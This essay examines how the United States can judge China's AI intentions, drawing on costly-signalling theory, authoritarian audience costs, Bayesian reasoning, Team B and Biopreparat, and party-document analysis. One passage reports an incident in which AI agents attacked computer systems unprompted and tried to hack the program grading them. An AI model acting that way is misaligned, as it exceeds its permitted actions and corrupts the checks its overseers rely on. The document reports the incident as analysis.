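# Judging a rival government's AI intentions, and whether an authoritarian technocracy pursues AI recklessly

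## What is being judged, and why does it matter?

Governments set the pace of their AI programmes partly by what they expect a rival to do. For the United States, that rival is China. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, American politicians and company heads have said that the two countries are racing to build more capable systems, and some add that a one-party state will take risks that American companies avoid. The first claim is about what the Chinese government wants, and the second is about how much danger it will accept.

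In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the American journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he kept hearing in conversations about AI safety. It holds that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't do so unless China does too. Since China won't slow down, America can't either. This conclusion depends on the claim about China, which may be the part of the argument that its proponents know least about. Thompson reports that very clever people in the AI industry repeatedly told him they were no China experts, then defended an American strategy built on a view of China.

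"China won't slow down" is a claim about intentions that can mean two things. Chinese leaders may intend to press on whatever America does, or they may only be unwilling to go first, in which case they might still slow down alongside the United States under an agreement that each side could check. The argument that America cannot slow down because China won't works only if the first meaning is right. If the second is right, each government is waiting for the other, and it follows only that America cannot slow down alone.

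People in power still use the argument. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead America's biggest AI risk, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI because "we will lose our edge to China", and said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

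Even someone who wants AI development to slow down can reason this way. Days before Johnson spoke, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company and, eventually, coordination with authoritarian governments. But he set a limit, which the newsletter writer Stefan Bauschard, who quotes the passage on China and disputes much of it, summarises in *The Race to What?* (2026): democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. So although Amodei thinks a slowdown is urgent, how large he thinks it can be depends on a judgement about China.

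People in Beijing also draw inferences about American intentions. China's foreign ministry objected to Amodei's essay, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Two days later, the state-run Global Times published Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), in which Chinese experts treated Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal as a single policy of containing China.

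Misjudging China's intentions is harmful in either direction. If Americans wrongly believe that China will never slow down, they lose an agreement they could have had. Their belief may also come from companies that benefit from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing, wrote that American companies often invoke the Chinese threat when they lobby against regulation. If Americans wrongly believe that China will slow down, they may fall behind a government that could, on Amodei's account, dominate democracies militarily. A false belief in Beijing could also be dangerous. According to a 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics, which Bauschard cites, Chinese leaders who thought that American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough might move against Taiwan, or against the American AI effort itself, before the advantage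 became permanent.

### Want, believe, can, risk

Talk of a "race" usually combines four questions: what the government wants, what it believes about AI, what it is able to do, and how much danger it will accept in pursuit of its goals.

The first question is about intention, meaning what a government aims to do. The aim that alarms people most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. A government can care a lot about AI without aiming for AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an expert Thompson interviewed, says that Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that China's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", means AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. People disagree about whether Chinese plans also include AGI, partly because the official Chinese term, *tongyong rengong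 zhineng*, can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

A government's beliefs need to be judged separately from its aims, because two governments with the same aims will behave differently if only one thinks AGI is a few years away. Sheehan thinks Americans fit every new result into a story that ends in AGI, while China's leaders weigh the same results without that ending in mind. Beliefs about how much power AGI would bring matter as much as beliefs about when it will arrive. Sheehan reports Bessent's view that a China with superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country in permanent subservience. Nuclear security specialists, Sheehan says, find this very hard to accept. A government that shares their doubts has less reason to hurry, even if it would like to have AGI one day.

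Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, observes that each country imagines the future of AI in terms of what it already has. Americans have plenty of chips and expect software to improve itself in a sudden burst. Chinese researchers have fewer chips and a deep robotics industry, and they tend to expect slower progress through machines that learn from the physical world. Qian worries that neither side would recognise what the other was building. If an American looks for an American-style AGI project in China and finds none, that is weaker evidence about China's intentions than it may seem.

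Capability is the easiest of the four to measure. It depends largely on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models, and on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. In late 2026 the United States leads in both, but by much more in compute. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. The estimate appears in a policy paper by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and wants Washington to protect the American lead in chips. Those laboratories remain close to the frontier and are especially strong in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify.

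The fourth question concerns danger, above all loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The answers to the other three questions don't settle it. A government might badly want AGI, believe it is near, and have the chips to build it, yet still test every model for a year before deploying it.

Suppose a Chinese province opens a large data centre. The builders may be after AGI, but they may equally want cloud services for local factories, independence from American suppliers, or a good growth figure to report to Beijing. If the data centre is small by American standards, the reason for that is also unclear. In a debate that the newsletter ChinaTalk staged in early 2025, an imaginary believer says that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if American export controls did not stand in the way. An imaginary sceptic replies that China added more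 than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them over small, often underused sites, so the obstacle is a lack of conviction. A photograph of the building would not show whether capability or belief explains its size, or how carefully anyone tests the models inside.

American actions are no easier to interpret from Beijing. In January 2026, PolitiFact reported that experts thought the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China would erode the American lead. A Chinese analyst could read the decision as confidence, as a favour to Nvidia, or as a sign that Washington does not fully believe its own talk of a race. Outsiders can learn most from costly signals, which are actions whose drawbacks would deter a government with other intentions.

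### What counts as reckless

Amodei writes that building AI too fast "is reckless". In ordinary speech that is fair enough, but it makes recklessness a matter of speed, and a fast developer may be careful while a slow one is careless. In a stricter sense, recklessness is knowingly accepting a serious danger without the precautions that a careful actor in the same position would take. Three tests follow from that definition:

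1. Does the government recognise the danger?
2. Are its precautions in proportion to the danger?
3. Will it stop when someone warns it, or when something goes wrong?

A government is reckless if it passes the first test and fails either of the others. If it fails the first, it is ignorant, which may be just as deadly but calls for a different remedy, because evidence may move an ignorant government, while a reckless one has already seen it. A government that arranges not to hear bad news is somewhere in between. Critics who say that Chinese leaders do not take AGI seriously will therefore struggle to argue that those leaders are also reckless about it. ChinaTalk's believer makes a related argument that people who doubt transformative AI is possible have no reason to fear it, so the fears that prominent Chinese thinkers have voiced suggest that some of them do believe in it.

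Amodei charges that the Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, so this is a prediction that China will fail the second test, and it leaves the first one open. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of Thompson's interviewees, makes the case harder to judge. He says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then build on the solutions. That is a sensible division of labour if American methods work and carry over to Chinese models, but it is reckless in the strict sense if the companies suspect that the methods do not carry over and press on regardless. Whether they are reckless therefore depends on what they know, which is why the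 first test has to come first.

The judgment also depends on which danger is meant. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot, ERNIE, in March 2023, but waited months for China's internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before opening it to the public. ChinaTalk's sceptic seems right to take this as evidence that Beijing will hold back AI to protect control and social stability. But the delay was about what a chatbot might say to citizens, so it does not show that Beijing would also delay a model that might escape its operators.

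The same tests apply to the United States. Amodei's essay describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. This was clearly a warning, and Johnson's answer, that companies "can self-regulate", looks poor on the third test, although a moratorium is only one way to heed a warning and Johnson does not speak for the whole government. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that favoured outside evaluators of the kind he had proposed.

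### Authoritarian technocracy, and who "China" is

An authoritarian technocracy is a state without competitive elections in which technically trained officials and long-range plans play a large part in policy. People might expect engineers with a fifteen-year plan to be careful with AI, but expect less care from rulers who can't be voted out.

China is the main case because it is the only such state whose companies come near the American frontier, and because most of the evidence and nearly all of the argument concern it. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, also fits the definition. According to a 2024 essay in Project Syndicate, both countries run national AI strategies from the top, put state money into AI companies, and give those companies data that Western firms would find legally hard to obtain. Emirati companies, for instance, have trained models on anonymised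 hospital records. The Emirates differ from China in what they can buy and from whom. Their flagship company, G42, has the national security adviser as its chairman and Microsoft as a minority shareholder. In 2023 it signed a $100 million supercomputer deal with the Californian company Cerebras, when Western governments were restricting chip exports to China. Because the Emirati government relies on foreign partners in this way, there are people outside the country who can object to what it does, which is much less true of China's government.

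Singapore is a borderline case of authoritarian technocracy. It has the planners and the technically trained officials, but it also holds contested elections, even if the same party has won all of them since 1959. Neither Singapore nor the Emirates competes with the United States to build the most capable models, so neither has had to choose between being cautious and trying to lead. China's conduct is more interesting because it does face that choice.

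"China" is shorthand for many people. The country is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the ministries, courts and local governments. The Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders under Xi, makes the main political decisions. It is part of the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, usually meets once a year and adopts the documents that set the national direction. One of these, the 2024 resolution on reform, proposed a system for overseeing AI security.

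The State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang, is China's cabinet. In 2017 it set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The ministries and regulators below it turn such goals into funding and rules, and the goals can change in the process. After the Politburo spoke in 2023 of developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used the phrase in a funding round that also covered humanoid robots and the metaverse, for projects that planned data centres of just 1,024 chips. Local governments, including Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, have announced their own programmes.

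Private companies build most of the models that foreigners worry about, and their founders can be far more ambitious than the officials. Liang Wenfeng, whose company DeepSeek has been funded by its parent firm, High-Flyer, has said that its goal is AGI, and Thompson cites a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 that supports this. ChinaTalk concluded in 2025 that asking "Is China racing to AGI?" means treating China as a single actor, when its founders, officials and investors want different things.

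The people inside these companies have motives that did not come from any ministry. Irene Zhang, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year but keeps working on it. He writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training, other companies would still develop models that ended his career. Thompson heard nearly the same argument in America, with China in the place of rival companies. Readers can learn a good deal about Liu's position from his post, but almost nothing about what the Politburo wants.

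## When can a rival's words or acts be believed?

Suppose an American official asks the Chinese government whether it has a secret crash programme, meaning a centrally directed effort that concentrates money, chips and people on reaching AGI quickly. If the government says no, the official learns almost nothing, because a government with such a programme would want to hide it and would also say no. Political scientists call this kind of statement cheap talk, because the speaker faces no penalty if it is false. They have spent more than fifty years working out what makes other statements and acts more credible.

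### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided evidence about a state into signals and indices. Signals, such as diplomatic notes, mean whatever governments have come to agree that they mean, and a dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices, as Snyder puts it in *Robert Jervis* (2000), are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake".

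An index can be behavior that was never meant as a message. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took their silence as a sign that they were secretly working on a bomb, and told Stalin so in a letter. But an index is only as reliable as the observer's theory of what the behavior indicates. A government that knows the theory can exploit it, for example by letting a few physicists keep publishing to hide a bomb project.

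AI weakens one of the traditional indices, the kind of equipment a government builds. A missile silo has few civilian uses, but foundation models are large AI models that can do many different jobs. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that they are so easy to convert from civilian to military use that outsiders struggle to tell why a state is developing them.

A government's words can sometimes be believed even without action to back them. In 1876 the Russian Tsar wanted to know whether Germany would stay neutral if he went to war with Austria. Bismarck let him know that Germany would not permit a death-blow to Austria, and a Russian diplomat later wrote that this was why Russia dropped the idea. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), uses the episode to explain when such statements are credible. Bismarck moved no troops, but he risked turning a friendly Tsar against him,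 and he was unlikely to do that for a bluff. A government that denies having a secret AI programme takes no such risk, because a denial is what its rival hopes to hear.

### Paying to be believed

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a signal credible. A leader sinks costs by spending something up front that he cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties his hands by setting up a penalty that he suffers only if he breaks his word, typically by making a public commitment that people at home will punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs.

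Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders bluff, since leaders in his model do not. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offered part of an answer. Mobilisation costs money whatever happens next, but it also makes victory more likely if war comes, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Slantchev's model includes both effects, and bluffing is possible in it.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two types of cost to Fearon's two, classifying all four by when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. The new types are instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs at the outset but can partly recover by acting as promised. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), researchers at the Georgetown University think tank CSET identified AI examples of all four.

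| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it falls due if the sender reneges | A public commitment to test models; a vote in a multilateral body |
| Sunk | Now | No | Licensing rules for algorithms; large testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
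| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

A sacrifice, however large, is evidence of a rival government's intentions only if the kind of government that the observer is trying to rule out would be unwilling to make it. The licensing delay that Beijing imposed on Baidu's ERNIE fails this test, because a government bent on controlling speech would gladly accept the delay whether or not it also had a crash AI programme.

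Let *c* be what a government gives up to send a sunk-cost signal, *h* what an honest government gains from being believed, and *d* what a deceiver gains. The signal separates the two only if *d* < *c* < *h*, so that the honest government sends it and the deceiver doesn't. If *d* is larger than *h*, no value of *c* meets this condition.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that advanced AI creates this situation. They imagine the United States trying to convince its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could get its way everywhere and keep doing so. If believed, an honest America gains peace, but a deceitful one gains peace and then domination, so it will accept any sunk or instalment cost that the honest one would.

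Tied-hands commitments look better because they penalize a government only if it breaks its promise. But the penalty must exceed what the government would gain by breaking it, and someone must still have the power to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, such as assets that a state places in escrow and gets back if it honors its commitment. They also consider guarantees that would make the forbidden act impossible. These are hard to check because a rival would have to know that no hidden AI systems existed, which might require tracking large amounts of compute across the whole country.

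Patell and Guest write about American restraint, but their logic applies to any country making the promise. If China had a secret crash programme, its leaders would have more reason than innocent ones to sign declarations and fund safety institutes. The problem is less severe when rivals also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that America is near one, because a modest increase in confidence may then be enough to keep them from doing anything drastic. Quek's experiments suggest starting with reducible costs, which made signals more credible even when they were low, while sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs helped only when they were high.

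### Can an autocracy tie its hands?

A leader can bind himself to a public threat or promise only if someone can punish him for going back on it. When that punishment would come from people at home, political scientists call it an audience cost. They long assumed that democracies have an advantage in making believable threats and promises, because voters can remove a leader.

Leaders can also be removed without a vote. In 1964 senior Soviet officials deposed Nikita Khrushchev after making sure of the KGB's support, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. They could act because Khrushchev didn't personally control the secret police and their careers didn't depend on him. Foreigners could see that he was vulnerable because Western newspapers had reported his political troubles for years. Plotting is riskier under personalist rule, where neither colleagues nor institutions effectively check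 the leader. Saddam Hussein, for example, could find and punish a plotter, and many of his officials would have lost power if he fell.

Military disputes between 1946 and 1999 fit this account. When a democracy or single-party state made a threat or used force, the estimated chance that the target would respond with military action was about 27 per cent. The chance was 48 per cent for personalist regimes and 44 per cent for new democracies. If targets resist less when they think a threat is genuine, foreign governments found established single-party states about as believable as established democracies. On this reasoning, the credibility of China's public commitments depends less on its lack of elections than on whether anyone in the Politburo could still punish Xi Jinping for breaking one.

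Ordinary Chinese citizens can be an audience too. Li and Chen (2018) ran survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults and found that empty threats and empty commitments both drew substantial disapproval, because respondents worried about China's international reputation. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two more, described in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). They gave respondents a hypothetical crisis in one and selectively reminded them of recent events in the other, then measured approval of the government's handling of its territorial and maritime disputes.

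Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government didn't carry out. They also thought better of a government that justified its present restraint by invoking future success. So a Chinese leader who wants to commit himself has to be specific, because vague statements can win approval without obliging him to act. A promise to lead the world in AI sounds more like one of these vague statements.

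Chinese leaders can also show that they are under pressure by allowing anti-foreign protests. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that the decision to allow or stifle such a protest is informative because these protests are risky for the government and damaging to repress.

All of this evidence comes from public disputes between states. A promise not to race towards AGI is harder to enforce, because the people who are supposed to punish a breach have to find out about it and then care. Democracies probably have some advantage in finding out, since they have a free press and an opposition that gains from embarrassing the government. Their advantage may be much smaller when it comes to whether the public cares. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if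 America seemed to benefit.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule is a way to check whether a piece of evidence deserves the weight people give it. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The figures that follow are illustrative and are not estimates about the real China.

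Say an analyst gives a 20 per cent chance to a secret Chinese crash programme, which is odds of 1 to 4. Beijing then denies that it has one. The analyst thinks a government with a programme would issue a denial 90 per cent of the time, and a government without one 95 per cent of the time. The ratio is 90 to 95, and her estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 19. (A refusal to deny it would have told her more. The ratio would have been 10 to 5, and the estimate would have risen to 33 per cent.)

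Next she looks for an unusual concentration of advanced chips and finds none. The chance of finding nothing would be 30 per cent if there were a programme and 90 per cent if there were not. That ratio of one to three lowers her estimate from 19 per cent to about 7. The search was worth doing because finding a concentration would have raised her estimate to about 62 per cent, based on a ratio of 70 to 10.

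Secrecy can make the search less informative in two ways. If the government scatters the chips among ordinary data centres, the chance of finding nothing despite a programme might be 80 per cent instead of 30, and a blank result would lower the estimate only from 19 per cent to about 17. A state that hides its ordinary business will also have some suspicious buildings even when it is innocent, so the chance of finding nothing when there is no programme might be 60 per cent instead of 90. If the chance of missing a real programme were still 30 per cent, a blank result would then lower the estimate to about 11 per cent. The analyst should settle both figures before she looks, because afterwards she could very easily decide that she had never expected to find anything.

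She can also fool herself by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose electricity records show no unusual demand and satellite pictures show no new large buildings. If she treats each as a fresh search and multiplies by one third each time, her estimate falls below 1 per cent. But a programme that escaped the first search because its chips were scattered would escape the other two for the same reason. After the first search found nothing, she should have expected the others to find nothing too, whether or not a programme existed, so their results should barely change her estimate. She should be equally careful with alarming evidence. Three newspapers that rely on one leak count as one source, and fifty provincial officials who repeat a leader's phrase have not each reached his conclusion independently.

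### The case for giving up

Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame thinks that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. He explained why in a policy brief for the journal International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Knowing a state's goals doesn't help much either, because a state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating its rivals.

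Rosato is just as doubtful about costly signals. Great powers rarely make deep cuts in their arsenals, since that would leave them vulnerable, and they need a mix of weapons that others can't classify as offensive or defensive. They join institutions whose rules they can break. Their past conduct is a guide only if the leader, goals and circumstances are all unchanged.

Intentions also change, so a government that reads its rival correctly today still can't know what the next leader will want, or what the same leader will want once the balance of power shifts. Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), examines the cases that others cite as examples of trust, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and still competed for security.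 The problem may be worse with AI because, as Patell and Guest point out, no official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would confer, so nobody can say how it would change their aims.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd and two other scholars replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). Glaser had already argued, in a passage that Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), that a military build-up can convince a rival that a state is more dangerous than the rival had believed. If that is right, Bayes' rule implies that when a state does not make a build-up that a dangerous state would have made, its rival should think it less dangerous.

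The standard of confidence is also too high for most purposes. A government deciding whether to inspect, negotiate or speed up its own research can act differently at a probability of 7 per cent than at 20, without being confident about its rival's intentions. Joseph O'Mahoney, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, similarly argues that too much scepticism about evidence of motives in general leaves people understanding less of why governments act. Rosato is also writing about plans to use force over the medium to long term. Whether a country is running a crash programme this year is a narrower question, and a programme of that size needs chips, buildings and electricity.

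His point about change is harder to answer. It means that any estimate of a rival's intentions can go out of date, and that an agreement needs checks that continue after it is signed. A dispute in International Security in the summer of 2026 shows the risk of inferring stable conduct from stable aims. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan had used official Chinese statements to argue that Beijing's goals have been consistent. One objection in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) was that China's tolerance for risk has grown with its capabilities even if its goals have stayed the same. This matters for AI because a government could keep the same modest aims for twenty years and still become reckless in pursuing them.

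### What leaders and spies relied on

Yarhi-Milo studied what information officials use to judge an adversary. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents on three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She tested three explanations. Observers might rely on costly acts other than arming, such as joining a treaty or invading a neighbour. They might rely on changes in military strength. Or they might attend selectively, with leaders focusing on vivid and personal information and intelligence services on what they measure best.

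The theory of costly signals explains why an act should carry weight, but not which acts observers will notice. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty, which limited each side to 2,250 delivery vehicles for strategic weapons, and in December it invaded Afghanistan. Both acts were costly in the theory's sense, but they suggested opposite intentions. President Carter's advisers had disagreed about Soviet aims long before the invasion. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was much more suspicious than Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and the two men also differed over which acts to notice.

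Yarhi-Milo found that selective attention fitted all three cases best. Leaders relied heavily on their impressions from meeting their opponents in person. Intelligence services inferred intentions mainly from weapons, which they could count and track over time. She leaves open whether any of them judged correctly, but for the leaders the outcomes are well known. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits, while some of his own officials thought he was being fooled. Trusting personal impressions ended in catastrophe for Chamberlain and success for Reagan, which is a reason not to put much weight on them.

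All three of Yarhi-Milo's cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of dictatorships are too thin to show how their officials reasoned. Nobody has comparable evidence of how Beijing judges Washington.

### Team B

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts see the agency's secret evidence and write a competing estimate of Soviet strategic aims. The historian Richard Pipes led the group, which became known as Team B. It accused the CIA's analysts of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as you would in its place. According to Team B, American officials assumed that Soviet officials shared their belief that nobody could win a nuclear war, and so explained away the size of the Soviet arsenal. Team B concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

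The complaint about method was partly right. Soviet military writers did discuss how to win a nuclear war, and an analyst who only counts missiles learns little about their purpose. But the estimate itself proved inaccurate. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and it had fewer than half that number. By 1983 the CIA had concluded that Soviet weapons procurement had barely grown since the mid-1970s. Team B had also treated the generals' doctrine as the Politburo's plan, but former Soviet officials interviewed by American researchers after the Cold War described leaders who dreaded nuclear war.

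Team B's treatment of submarines was worse. It looked for evidence that the Soviet navy could detect American submarines by some means other than sound, and found none. It then suggested that the lack of evidence might mean such a system was already in service. This breaks Bayes' rule, because if finding no evidence makes a secret system more likely, finding evidence must make it less likely, which nobody on Team B would have accepted. An analyst who always treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment will raise the estimate whatever the search finds.

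### The treaty that hid a weapons programme

People who assume the worst of a rival are sometimes right, though. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling germ weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed such weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. The programme stayed largely hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

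The treaty had no inspections, so a government that meant to cheat could sign it almost as easily as one that meant to comply. The signature therefore deserved roughly the same weight as the denial in the illustrative calculation. There was also no obvious index to look for, because plants that make vaccines and plants that make weapons use much of the same equipment. Hickey describes a similar difficulty with AI models. The evidence that eventually counted came from an accident and a defector, neither of which the Soviet government had chosen to supply. Biopreparat employed thousands of people and lasted for about fifteen years, so a project of that size need not leak within a year or two.

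Soviet officials misread the Americans in turn. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The renunciation was sincere and required a real sacrifice, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to America in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe it. They were running a secret programme and assumed the Americans were too. Jervis warned in a later article on deterrence that policies misfire when leaders do not understand how the other side sees the world, and in this case the renunciation failed to reassure the people it was most important to convince.

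Mirror-imaging can therefore make a rival look safer than it is, as Team B alleged, or more dangerous, as it did to Alibek. Correcting for it by assuming the worst only replaces one fixed assumption with another. Zilan Qian's warning about looking for an American-style AGI project in China applies to both errors, since an analyst who finds none may relax too soon or decide that the Chinese have hidden it.

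Snyder credits Jervis with observing that leaders also overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm its actions cause, and underestimate how far it is reacting to them. This mistake is easier to make about a state pictured as a single mind. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman Go program. The Chinese researchers repeatedly treated the abilities of DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, as an extension of American state power. An American who takes a DeepSeek founder's remarks about AGI as Politburo policy is making the same inference. It is more defensible in China's case, because the party can direct a private company in ways that Washington usually can't, but that power doesn't show that the party has used it.

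## How are official plans and speeches read?

Most of what the Chinese party-state publishes is meant for its own officials, who have to turn it into budgets, rules and targets. Misleading them is risky, because they may carry out instructions that leaders didn't mean. A party document can therefore be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than a statement to a rival government denying a secret AI programme. This holds only if the reader understands the document roughly as a Chinese official would.

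*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, updates a Cold War method for reading official plans and speeches. CIA analysts relied on the method in the 1970s, when they often had no other way to follow Chinese politics. It fell out of favour as China opened up and foreigners could talk to Chinese researchers. Wang thinks it is useful again because, under Xi Jinping, foreigners have lost access to archives and data and the party has tightened its control of the press.

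To interpret an official plan or speech, a reader identifies the audience, ranks the source, finds the fixed phrases in the text, and compares them with earlier wording. The reader then watches whether officials repeat those phrases and whether funding and rules follow.

### Audience and rank

China's leaders, like those of any large organisation, have to agree among themselves and then get their subordinates to carry out what they agreed. They reach agreement in private. The party has a classified system, about which outsiders know little, and many internal papers, called *neibu*, which circulate only within particular work units. Officials can argue in the *neibu* papers, but the argument is usually over by the time the results appear in the open system, *gongkai*, which includes party newspapers, state broadcasts and government announcements.

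The report that the party's general secretary delivers to the Party Congress every five years is the highest-ranking public text. Holly Snape, a political scientist who worked on the official English translation in 2017, writes in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* that drafting the report usually takes about a year of research, discussion and revision. A leader who wants an idea in the report floats it in advance. Jiang Zemin, for instance, gave his longest account of his "Three Represents" doctrine in July 2001, more than a year before a congress report introduced it. The report is therefore good evidence of what the leaders would endorse as a group, which may differ from what the top leader wanted.

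| Source | Who stands behind it | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, Central Committee plenum communiqués, five-year plans | The leadership as a group | Settled national policy |
| State Council opinions | The cabinet | How the government means to carry out that policy |
| Ministry plans | One ministry, or several that sign together | What those ministries have taken on |
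| People's Daily editorials | The Central Committee, which approves them | How officials should understand a policy |
| People's Daily commentator articles | The Central Committee again, with less weight | The same, usually on a narrower point |
| Columns under a collective pen name | A writing team inside a party body or newspaper | The line on one subject |
| Signed articles | The author | One view among several inside the party |

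This ranking is rough, since plans and newspaper articles serve different purposes. An editorial has the Central Committee's approval, but a ministry plan is more likely to come with money. Wang also warns that the ranking describes tendencies and doesn't always hold.

Signed articles are the easiest to overrate. In 2015 Qu Qingshan, who ran the Central Committee's office for party history, wrote about the timetable for Xi's "Chinese Dream". He was probably as well informed as anyone, and the leaders may have agreed with him. But Wang calls the article only semi-authoritative because Qu used his own name and published it in a newspaper that belongs to Beijing's municipal party committee. The authority of essays in the party's theory journal Qiushi, such as the one that warned in November 2026 about AI escaping human control, also depends on who signed them and for whom.

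### Finding the phrase

A *tifa* is a fixed official phrase by which the party announces a judgement or policy to its own officials. Li Chi, who began the English-language study of these phrases in the 1950s, wrote that they stand out in Chinese prose "like the hard and dark knots of the bark of a tree". Wang gives four marks for telling a tifa from an ordinary slogan:

1. It expresses a political judgement, and party media repeat it word for word.
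2. It has a clear line of authority, usually back to the Central Committee.
3. The party distributes it to its organs, through documents, newspapers and compulsory study sessions.
4. It often names or settles a conflict between two aims, which Marxists call a contradiction.

Chinese officials take exact wording seriously. In 2019 a student at the Central Party School asked why it was wrong to say that the party had changed "from a revolutionary party to a ruling party", when two former leaders, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, had said the same thing. The professor answered that the Central Committee used a much longer formula and that nobody should shorten it. The wording mattered because the party was reasserting that it was still revolutionary as well as ruling, and the short version implied that it was no longer revolutionary.

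A single changed adjective can signal a reform. Until 2013, Chinese party leaders said that markets had a "fundamental" role in allocating resources, and from then on they said "decisive". It therefore helps to compare a new document with older ones, as insiders do. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report* describes a Chinese security scholar tracing each slogan in the 2022 report to the speech or plan where it first appeared, and drawing conclusions from every small change.

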